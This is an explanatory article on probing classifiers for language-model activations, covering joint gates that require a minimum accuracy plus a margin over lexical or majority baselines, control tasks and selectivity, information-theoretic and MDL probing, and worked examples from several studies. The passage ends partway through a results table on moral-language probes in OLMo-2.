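# Joint thresholds for probe results: minimum accuracy plus a margin over a baseline

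## What a probe is and why its accuracy is tested twice

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to find out whether those activations carry some property of the input. Activations are the numbers a network computes while turning its input into an output. The property can be almost anything people can label, such as the part of speech of a word, the emotion in a message, or whether a request is harmful. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2022 review of the method, traces it to studies from 2015 that looked for grammatical and semantic information in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Researchers now use probes widely on large language models.

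A probing experiment produces a score, usually accuracy, which is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. Some studies count that score as a signal only if it reaches a minimum accuracy and also exceeds the score of a simple baseline by a minimum amount. Such a rule is a joint gate. Explicit joint gates are recent, and most come from 2026 preprints, several by one author or one company.

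### The experiment step by step

In Belinkov's notation, a trained model *f* takes in a text *x*, and its layer *l* produces a representation, *f_l(x)*. A much smaller classifier *g* predicts a property *z* from *f_l(x)*. Researchers train *g* on labelled texts and keep the weights of *f* frozen, so the training cannot put the property into *f*.

In the preprint *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) followed this procedure to ask whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, represents the emotion a person describes. They chose ten emotions from a crowdsourced set of conversations and took 400 short descriptions for each. One text labeled "angry" reads "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball." They ran all 4,000 texts through the model and recorded the activations at the embedding layer and the 28 layers above it. At each of these 29 levels,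 they averaged the activations over a text's tokens (words or pieces of words), which turned each description into a list of 3,072 numbers.

They then set 20% of the texts aside and trained a separate probe for each layer on the remaining 80%. The probe was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives each of the 3,072 numbers a weight for each emotion, adds up the weighted numbers and predicts the emotion with the highest total. To choose a layer, the researchers used cross-validation within the training texts, repeatedly training on four fifths of them and scoring the probe on the remaining fifth. Layer 11 scored best. They ran its probe on the texts they had set aside only after making this choice, and it predicted the right emotion 63.6% of the time.

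The held-out texts matter because a classifier with thousands of weights can fit its training labels without finding anything general. Using a linear classifier addresses a different problem: if a representation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complex probe can extract whatever the input contains. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates this with a camera. A network can learn to classify a camera's photographs, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to classify images. Linear probes are less able to learn a task this way, though they still can to some extent. Researchers measure this by selectivity, the drop in a probe's accuracy when they replace the real labels with random ones.

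### A score of 87.8

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probing score of 87.8 is high or low, which is impossible to tell without a comparison. Hewitt includes the comparison in the hypothesis that a representation has features that a given family of functions can use to predict the property on held-out examples, and that these features predict it better than a baseline representation does. Whether 87.8 is high therefore depends on the baseline, and researchers use several.

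The weakest comparison is the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. It is 0.5 for two equally common classes and 0.1 for the ten emotions. When the classes differ in size, a majority-class baseline is more demanding. It always gives the most common answer, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the test set.

Another baseline trains the same kind of probe on the activations of a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a probe often scores above chance, because random layers scramble the input without erasing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives figures for a related method, which searches activations for features and trains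 no probe. Three untrained models scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and their trained versions scored between 0.76 and 0.84. Depending on the model, 36% to 52% of the trained version's lead over chance was present before training. Hewitt reports a starker case in part-of-speech tagging, where a nonlinear probe reached 97.0% on the second layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 97.1% on a representation whose context-processing part was random.

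The most important baseline for language models doesn't use the network at all. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how to build one for a probe that flags unsafe prompts. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers, one per vocabulary word. Each number reflects how often the word occurs in the prompt, weighted so that words found in fewer prompts count more (TF-IDF). A logistic regression then learns from these lists in the same way the probe learns from activations. The study tried four text-only inputs, including short character sequences and prompt length alone, and used the best one as its baseline.

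A floor is the score that a simple baseline reaches without the representation under test. A lexical floor is the score of a baseline that uses only which words a text contains. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses the term for a word-count classifier. The margin is the probe's score minus the floor. In the emotion experiment, the probe scored 63.6%, which is 53.6 points above chance. A TF-IDF classifier scored 54.6% on the same task, so most of that gain could be reached from vocabulary alone, and the margin is 9.0 points.

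The lexical floor depends on the task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone detected toxic messages and attempts to break a model's safety rules with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) For sentiment, word counts reached only 0.83, while a detector that reads activations reached 0.97. The paper's explanation is that sentiment depends on how words combine, as in "not bad".

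### Where each test fails alone

Suppose a probe on a model's activations sorts requests into harmful and harmless, and 950 of the 1,000 test requests are harmless. If the probe scores 95%, it is no more accurate than a rule that always answers "harmless". It may have missed all 50 harmful requests, yet it would still pass an accuracy threshold of 70%, or even 90%. Balancing the classes does not remove the problem, because the harmful requests may share a few telltale words that allow a word-count classifier to score 95% too.

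A margin without a minimum accuracy can mislead when both accuracies are low. On 200 test texts split equally between two classes, the probe might label 116 correctly (58%) and the word-count classifier 92 (46%), a margin of 12 points. Random guessing would get about 100 right (50%), so the probe beats chance by only eight points. The other four points of the margin come from the baseline doing worse than chance.

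A floor can fall below chance. For example, if a majority-class baseline is tested on one text removed from a balanced set of 100, the more common label among the other 99 is always the opposite of the removed text's label, so the baseline gets every answer wrong. Reblitz-Richardson guards against such cases by taking the larger of the classifier's accuracy and one minus its accuracy. A floor of 46% then becomes 54%, and the margin in the example shrinks to four points.

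The accuracy threshold is still needed alongside the margin. A probe with 61% accuracy against a 50% baseline has a sound margin of 11 points but still mislabels 39 of every 100 texts. The activations may carry some information about the property, but whether that is enough depends on the claim. Researchers use the accuracy threshold to state how readable the property has to be.

### The joint gate as a formula

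Write *A* for the probe's accuracy, *F* for the floor, *a* for the accuracy threshold and *m* for the required margin. The probe passes if

*A ≥ a* and *A − F ≥ m*.

The margin condition is the same as *A ≥ F + m*. Both conditions are then lower limits on *A*, and a number that lies above two limits lies above the higher one. The gate therefore reduces to a single comparison:

*A ≥ max(a, F + m)*.

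The accuracy threshold has no effect once *F ≥ a − m*, because any probe with the required margin then scores at least *F + m*, which is already at least *a*. No probe can pass once *F > 1 − m*, because it would need an accuracy above 1.

Reblitz-Richardson uses *a* = 0.70 and *m* = 0.10. With these values, the accuracy threshold matters only when the floor is below 0.60, and no probe can pass when the floor is above 0.90.

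| Floor | Score needed to pass | Lead over the floor | Share of the baseline's errors the probe must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.70 | 24 points | 44% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 20 points | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 10 points | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 10 points | 33% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 points | 50% |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 10 points | 100% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | impossible | – |

The last column shows that a constant margin becomes harder to meet as the floor rises. For floors of 0.60 and above, the probe has to avoid a share *m / (1 − F)* of the baseline's errors, which rises from a quarter to all of them. The gate is most lenient at *F = a − m*, where both conditions require the same accuracy.

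Both invented probes fail. One scores 58% and needs 70%. The other scores 95%, but it has to beat a baseline of 95% by a margin that even a perfect score would not reach. We can't learn anything about the network from such a failure, because the dataset is too easy for the baseline. The remedy is a harder dataset. The toxicity and jailbreak detectors above are close to this situation, since the formula also applies to AUROC and word patterns already reach 0.90 to 0.98.

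The emotion probe, with 63.6% accuracy and a margin of 9.0 points over the baseline, would narrowly miss both thresholds. But the 70% accuracy threshold is hard to defend for this probe, because 70% is seven times chance with ten classes and only 1.4 times chance with two.

### The same probes over two floors

Kazei's single-author preprint *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports enough baselines to show how much the verdict on a probe depends on the baseline used. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, whether the question concerned events after the model's training data ended, and whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Three more probes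 repeated the tests for correctness and refusal on narrower sets of questions.

Each probe was compared with a majority-class baseline and four prompt-based baselines. The first prompt-based baseline used TF-IDF, and the second used measurable features of the text. The third added the subject area to those features, and the fourth also added a label for the question's likely difficulty. Kazei did not apply a joint threshold. The right-hand column below applies one, with a minimum accuracy of *a* = 0.70 and a margin of *m* = 0.10 over the strongest prompt-based baseline.

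| What the probe predicts | Probe | Majority floor (margin) | Strongest prompt-based floor (margin) | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 0.824 | 0.700 (+12.4) | 0.800 (+2.4) | 0.900 |
| Event after the training data | 0.982 | 0.622 (+36.0) | 0.952 (+3.0) | 1.052 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 0.894 | 0.732 (+16.2) | 0.820 (+7.4) | 0.920 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, recent events only | 0.870 | 0.626 (+24.4) | 0.774 (+9.6) | 0.874 |
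| Correct answer, older facts only | 0.848 | 0.527 (+32.1) | 0.818 (+3.0) | 0.918 |
| Correct answer, obscure older facts only | 0.805 | 0.667 (+13.8) | 0.830 (−2.5) | 0.930 |

All six probes pass against the majority floor, but none passes against the strongest prompt-based floor. The recent-event probe has the highest accuracy in the table but is the least informative. Nearly every question about a recent event names a year, so features of the text alone reach an accuracy of 0.952, which no probe could beat by ten points. Kazei treats this probe as a check that the questions work as intended and draws no conclusion from it about the model's internals.

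The two refusal probes are closer to the threshold. Kazei's standard is that a margin should exceed the variation between cross-validation folds. The refusal margins are about four times that variation, so both count as signal by that standard. But if the required margin *m* is ten points, both fail, one by 2.6 points and the other by 0.4. Whether these probes pass therefore depends entirely on the choice of *m*.

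### Readable is not the same as used

A pass supports only the claim that a classifier of the given kind can predict the property from the activations better than the tested baseline can. A stronger baseline might close the gap, as Kazei's figures show. A pass also doesn't show where the information comes from. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information decodable when a linear probe can extract it from a frozen model, and adds that this establishes only that the information is present in the model's parameters and inputs taken together.

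A pass does not show that the model uses the property. Belinkov explains that researchers train the model and the probe separately, and that the probe's score does not depend on what the model later does with its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that later layers may never use the property. To test for use, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and watching the output. Earlier interventions gave mixed results. Belinkov cites one study in which changes guided by a probe improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement, and another in which removing properties that probes could read well did not necessarily lower the model's performance much.

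*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026), a workshop paper, directly tests whether Llama-2-7B uses the directions that linear probes find for people's birth years. A linear probe for a number such as a year defines a direction in activation space. The researchers took the activations for a person born in, say, the 1920s and replaced the component along that direction with the component from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, its predicted birth decade should move towards the 1980s. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded birth years with the smallest error but failed this test. After the swap, the squared error against the new decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights decoded birth years less precisely, but swapping along its direction reduced the error to 7.1.

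The least-squares probe may have overfitted on Llama, since it had 4,096 weights and only 8,000 examples, and these probes had no held-out test. Overfitting is less of a concern for the paper's other testbed, a toy network, because the researchers could enumerate every input sequence of up to eight symbols, so the fit had no sampling noise. In that network too, the least-squares probe decoded best and its directions had almost no effect on the output.

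Even a single probe may pick up some information that affects the model's behaviour and some that doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, which are directions in activation space that a separate network had learned to identify. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

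A probe can also miss the ten-point gate even though its direction changes the model's output. Kazei took the direction from the refusal probe for recent events, which misses the gate by 0.4 points, and added it to the activations on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was slightly smaller than the activations themselves, the share of answers that opened with the wording of a refusal rose from 10% to 97%, although only 30% ended as actual refusals. Adding the direction for correct answers gave no comparable control.

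## Control tasks: how much a probe can learn by itself

A minimum accuracy doesn't show how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which use random labels, to measure this. The paper led researchers to judge probes partly by the difference between their accuracy on the real task and on the control task, years before the explicit joint thresholds of 2026.

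Hewitt's plain-language account, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, uses an invented language to explain the problem. The language's words fall into three grammatical classes, Q, R and S, but the representation has only two symbols, M and N, so it cannot separate all three classes. Real activations usually also carry the identity of each word. A probe that can read word identity can memorise which words belong to R and which to S, and then score well on a distinction that the representation does not encode.

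### A random label for every word

The main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags for grammatical classes such as noun or verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang draw one of these tags at random for each word type, or distinct word in the vocabulary. The word keeps that tag in every sentence, so if the draw makes "dog" an adverb, it is labeled an adverb throughout the training and test data. They draw the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the control task has roughly the same mix of labels as the real one.

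If *C(v)* is the random tag for word type *v*, the control labels for a sentence *x₁ … x_T* are *C(x₁) … C(x_T)*.

The language model cannot have learned these labels, because they did not exist when it was trained. The labels also follow no pattern, so knowing the label of "dog" doesn't help predict the label of "cat". A probe can succeed only by identifying each word from its activations and memorising the word's label from the probe's training data. This requires activations from which word identity is easy to read and a probe flexible enough to store thousands of arbitrary word-label pairs. If 3% of the test tokens are words absent from the probe's training data, even a probe that has memorised every training label scores only a little over 97%, because it has to guess the labels of the new words.

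Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*.

The control probe and the real probe take the same activations as input, so control accuracy is not a floor in the sense used so far, although the difference between their accuracies looks like a margin.

The second task is dependency edge prediction. In a dependency tree, each word except the root is attached to a parent, the word it depends on. In "The dog barked", "The" is attached to "dog", and "dog" to "barked". The probe picks the position of each word's parent. Sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position would not exist in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

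### Linear and multilayer probes

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first context-sensitive layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences from an annotated English corpus. They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix. The last column below gives the results after they adjusted each probe with selectivity in mind.

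| Task and probe | Task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Adjusted probe: selectivity (task accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 33.0 (97.0) |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 16.6 (97.2) |
| Tagging, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 15.4 (97.2) |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 7.9 (91.0) |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 6.2 (90.5) |
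| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 (92.8) |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises tagging accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on real labels may therefore come from the probe's flexibility rather than from anything in ELMo. On dependency edges, the gain on real labels is larger, at 3.3 points, but the probe with one hidden layer is slightly more accurate on random labels than on real ones.

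Making the probes smaller improved selectivity. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer tagging probe gained 12 points of selectivity and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it lowered the selectivity of the two-layer tagging probe from 4.2 to 3.4. Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity on tagging but greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges.

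### Two rankings of ELMo's layers

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity and added the version of ELMo with random context processing.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
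| Random context | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| First layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The first layer has higher accuracy with both probes, but the second has higher selectivity. The linear probe's accuracy is 0.6 points lower on the second layer than on the first for real tags, and 6.0 points lower for random ones. Selectivity also distinguishes the second layer from the random version, while the multilayer probe's accuracy does not. The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity may be easier to read there, and the probe may use it as a shortcut to the tag. Hewitt is cautious about this explanation and says only that the result reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

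The reversal is less consistent for dependency edges. A probe with a hidden layer is again more accurate on the first layer (92.5% against 89.5%) and more selective on the second (1.4 against −1.0). But the bilinear probe is both more accurate and slightly more selective (6.7 against 6.2) on the first layer. These selectivity figures don't fit Hewitt and Liang's statement that the second layer is more selective with every probe.

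### Two requirements and no cut-off

Hewitt and Liang ask for high task accuracy and low control accuracy together because either is easy to reach alone, the first with a large multilayer probe and the second with a very weak one. A weak probe that scored 40% on real tags and 5% on random ones would mislabel most words, but its selectivity of 35 would still be higher than that of every probe in the first table.

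Hewitt and Liang ask for both accuracy and selectivity, as a joint threshold does, but they set no minimum for either and chose the adjusted probes by judgement. For the bilinear probe, moderate dropout gave 90.4% accuracy and a selectivity of 16.7, while the setting they picked gave 91.0% and 7.9. A minimum selectivity of ten points would have reversed that choice. They also accept that a researcher may prefer a multilayer probe for dependency edges because it finds information that a bilinear probe misses.

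If the gate required 70% accuracy and a ten-point margin over control accuracy instead of over the floor, the unadjusted linear tagging probe would pass. Both multilayer probes would fail, because their control accuracy is above 90% and no probe can exceed that by ten points.

A fixed cut-off on selectivity would also be unreliable because selectivity depends on how well the control probe does. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two syntactic properties, the length of a dependency link and a word's depth in the tree. Both depend on context, whereas the control labels depend only on word identity, which a linear probe reads easily. Negative selectivity here means that the real task is harder than looking up a word, and the activations may still carry the property. In some tasks in the same study, selectivity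 exceeds the real probe's score because the control probe fails on unseen words and scores below zero. The low control score inflates selectivity, just as a floor below chance inflates a margin.

### Should a probe be as good as possible?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that researchers should hold probes back. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which the activations *R* reduce uncertainty about the label *T*:

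*I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)*.

*H(T)* is the uncertainty before anyone sees the activations, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second term cannot be calculated directly, but a probe's expected prediction loss (its cross-entropy) is never below it. Replacing the term with this loss gives a lower limit on the information, and a better probe brings that limit closer to the true value. On this view, a weak probe underestimates the information, and a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it.

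Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument. If no two words in context ever receive identical activations, the original sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe measures a fact about language rather than about the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the real question is how easily the information can be extracted, but they leave defining ease to later work.

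They also object to control tasks themselves. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the task lacks the ambiguity of real language. The ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising words, because that is part of knowing a language.

Their alternative keeps the real labels and replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word type. The gain is the information the activations give about the labels minus the information those word vectors give. They estimated this gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. Compared with fastText, a set of ready-made word vectors, BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech in only five languages, and the largest gain was 8.8% of the initial uncertainty, in Korean. For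 the labels on dependency links, the gain was positive in every language, but the largest was only 12.2%, in English.

The gain is similar to a lexical floor for single words, and it depends just as much on the choice of baseline. In Tamil, the estimated gain on parts of speech was −3.5% over fastText and 31.4% over word vectors trained from scratch on the task. A true gain cannot be negative, so the first figure also shows how much error the limited training data introduce.

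Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They split a probe's loss into three parts:

*loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + D*,

where *D* measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. *H(T)* is fixed, so a low loss can mean that the activations contain much information or that the probe has learned to use it well. The loss alone doesn't show which.

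Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and information gain are nearly the same criterion. If researchers measure both by loss and the randomisation is perfect, the errors of the two estimates differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe. The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels fit this assumption poorly once the random tags are fixed, because a linear probe predicted them from the activations with 71.2% accuracy.

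The experiments give weaker support than Zhu and Rudzicz claim. They compared more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish and report that the two criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They argue that this matches the correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of a single criterion, but those are only 0.06 to 0.18. A researcher could easily pick a different probe depending on which criterion they used.

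A margin over a word-only baseline addresses the concern that the probe has memorised words, and it also makes sense within Pimentel and colleagues' framework. But activations don't contain more information than the text, so no margin can show that they do.

### The cost of a correct answer

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a way to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Alice needs few bits for labels that the probe predicts well. Bob needs the probe too, so the total includes the bits needed to describe it.

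In one version of the measure, Alice doesn't send the probe's weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. If the activations have a clear structure for the property, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total code length stays small. Another version directly counts the bits needed to send the weights. Voita and Titov applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives code lengths from the second version, in thousands of bits.

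| ELMo layer | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Tagging code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was more than 50% longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code for the random tags was longer in all ten. Code length also varied less between training runs. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second with one random seed and lower accuracy with another.

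Measuring code length doesn't remove the disagreement about ELMo's layers. The real tags have a shorter code on the first layer, which accuracy also favors. Subtracting the tagging code from the control code gives 385 for the first layer and 509 for the second, so this difference favors the second layer, as selectivity does. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from whether one subtracts a control, regardless of the unit.

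Two probes with equal accuracy may need very different amounts of data or numbers of weights, so a margin in accuracy cannot address Voita and Titov's objection. A margin in bits could address it, and a joint gate would work the same way with that margin.

### Properties that the model did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a probe can find a property that was useless for the task a model was trained on. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose an answer, and a second version on the same amount of ordinary data.

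They then probed both versions for tense on other sentences, where guessing scores 50%. With one architecture, the probe reached 82.9% on the ordinary version and 82.8% on the version that did not need tense. The probe could not have memorised the words that signalled the answer in its test data, because they did not occur in its training data. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. In a related comparison on the full data, starting from random vectors instead lowered the tense score from 82.5% to 61.4%.

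Even a control task does not account for everything. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues had a model judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. It had no bearing on the answer, but a probe still detected it well above chance.

The tense probe would pass a joint threshold of 70% accuracy and ten points over the majority-class baseline, even though tense was useless in training. Comparing the ordinary version of the model with the version that could not use tense addresses part of this objection. The ordinary version scores only 0.1 points higher, so the training task contributed almost nothing to the probe's score. Testing whether a model uses the property still requires interventions.

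Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a related limit. Suppose some features of the activations reflect a person's gender and predict it perfectly, while others reflect profession, which is correlated with gender. A common kind of linear classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If the profession features also separate those examples correctly, giving them some weight moves the boundary farther away, so the probe uses them even though they don't improve its accuracy. Researchers therefore can't tell which features a probe used from a high score and a large margin over the baseline.

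### Selectivity as a check in later studies

In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) tested whether the language model RoBERTa represents related grammatical classes together. Their method relied on a multilayer probe for 17 parts of speech. They first checked this probe with a control task, as Hewitt and Liang had suggested, by assigning each word one of 17 arbitrary labels and retraining it for the same number of steps. The probe scored 96% on the real tags and 63% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 33 points.

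They set no threshold for selectivity. They accepted the probe because its selectivity was in line with that of probes in earlier work, citing Hewitt and Liang. The figure is in fact well above the 4.5 and 16.6 points of Hewitt and Liang's one-layer tagging probes, although the comparison is loose because the tag sets and data differ. Without a threshold, a result of 15 points would have been harder to judge.

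*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a different kind of check, rejecting a result when the control probe does as well as the real one. In one task, multilayer probes predicted the colour of an object, and a prediction counted as correct if the right colour was among the probe's ten highest-ranked guesses. On one Llama model the probe scored 0.824, which would have counted as a success without the control, but the control probe scored 0.882. The same happened on all six models. Only about eight colours occurred, so a probe could do well by learning which answers were common.

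Control tasks are harder to build when the label belongs to a whole text. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, because they test whether a probe memorises word types, but that it is less clear how to extend them to sentences. Some later work gives every example its own random label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions about images and takes a selectivity above 25 points as evidence that the result doesn't come from the probe's capacity. But random labels on some questions can't help a probe predict the labels of others, so on held-out questions the control probe should score about 25%, the chance level, however flexible it is. Selectivity is then little more than accuracy on the real task minus chance. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses the same kind of control but acknowledges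 that it does not measure capacity, and limits the probe to linear functions instead.

Random labels can instead be assigned by a feature other than word identity that the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes everything else the probe could use. Other studies of longer texts compare the probe with a lexical floor or with shuffled targets.

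## Moral language in OLMo-2: an accuracy threshold and a ten-point margin

The 0.70 accuracy threshold and ten-point margin in the earlier examples come from a preprint on when a language model learns to tell moral language from neutral language. Its sole author, Reblitz-Richardson of the company Distiller Labs, ran every experiment on one laptop and acknowledges extensive use of Anthropic's Claude for code and drafting.

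The study examines OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). Reblitz-Richardson used 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 training steps from step 0, when the weights are still random, to step 36,000. By then the model had trained on about 76 billion tokens, roughly 3% of the 2.2 trillion used to train the finished model.

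At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on each of the 16 layers. Each probe's input was a list of 2,048 numbers, the layer's activations averaged over the tokens of a sentence. Reblitz-Richardson used the same procedure for four sets of sentences, so differences between the four results should come from the sentences.

### Four sets of sentence pairs

Each set consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and the probe has to sort the two halves into the right classes.

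| Probe | Pairs | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 240 | She betrayed the woman | She greeted the woman |
| Sentiment | 210 | … excellent food … | … terrible food … |
| Syntax | 210 | She handed the finished report … | She handed finished the report … |
| Compositional moral | 200 | She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today | She lied to her parents to humiliate her younger brother today |

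The standard moral pairs in Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. These are the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people base moral judgements on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 1,200 candidate pairs from handwritten examples, and automatic filters and a language model judge screened them. The study uses 40 pairs per category.

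In a standard moral pair, a single word reveals the answer. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote the compositional pairs, in which the action stays the same and one or two other words determine whether it is morally good. There are four constructions, with 50 pairs each. In the table's example, the motive changes. In the others, a loaf of bread goes to a hungry or a wealthy stranger (target), a secret leaves a sister safe or hurt (consequence), and a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner (role reversal).

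Every compositional pair had to pass five checks. Each half had to have 8 to 20 words, and the two halves could differ in length by no more than two words. They had to share at least 60% of their content words. Neither could contain any of 47 strongly charged words, such as "murder" or "torture", and no sentence could occur twice. Meeting the overlap requirement took about five rounds of rewriting, because a contrast that depends on context tends to require changing several words. These checks apply only to the sentences, not to probe scores, although the overlap check happens to use the same figure, 0.60, as one of the rules for probes.

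### Three rules for the scores

A layer counts as encoding a property if its probe reaches an accuracy of 0.60. The property's onset is the first training step at which the mean accuracy over all 16 layers reaches 0.70. The compositional probe must also beat a TF-IDF baseline by at least ten points at each checkpoint.

The 0.60 rule never excludes a probe that meets the ten-point margin, because Reblitz-Richardson's way of scoring the word-count classifier keeps the floor at 0.50 or above. Among the four datasets, the 0.70 threshold raises the required score only for syntax, from 0.69 to 0.70, because the floor there is 0.59.

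The joint gate with *a* = 0.70 and *m* = 0.10 combines two rules that the study applies separately. The preprint uses the accuracy threshold to date the onset of all four properties and applies the margin only to the compositional probe. The margin appears in one sentence of the methods, and the results give leads over the floor without stating whether a checkpoint passed. The methods describe the approach as "transfer and lift, not a bag-of-words gate", where "lift" means the lead over the floor and a bag of words is a text reduced to its word counts.

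The released software's documentation does not show how Reblitz-Richardson first worded the margin. The *DeepSteer* 0.1.0 page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists seven benchmarks. The list includes the layer-by-layer moral probe but no compositional probe or ten-point rule.

### Probe scores and lexical floors

The preprint gives the floors, onset steps and accuracies below. The margins and the last two columns are calculated from those figures. Accuracies are means over the 16 layers.

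| Probe | Floor | Onset step | Accuracy at onset (margin) | Accuracy at step 36,000 (margin) | Score needed for the joint gate | Share of the baseline's errors avoided at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.760 (−10.0) | 0.960 (+10.0) | 0.96 | 71% |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.790 (−1.0) | 0.976 (+17.6) | 0.90 | 88% |
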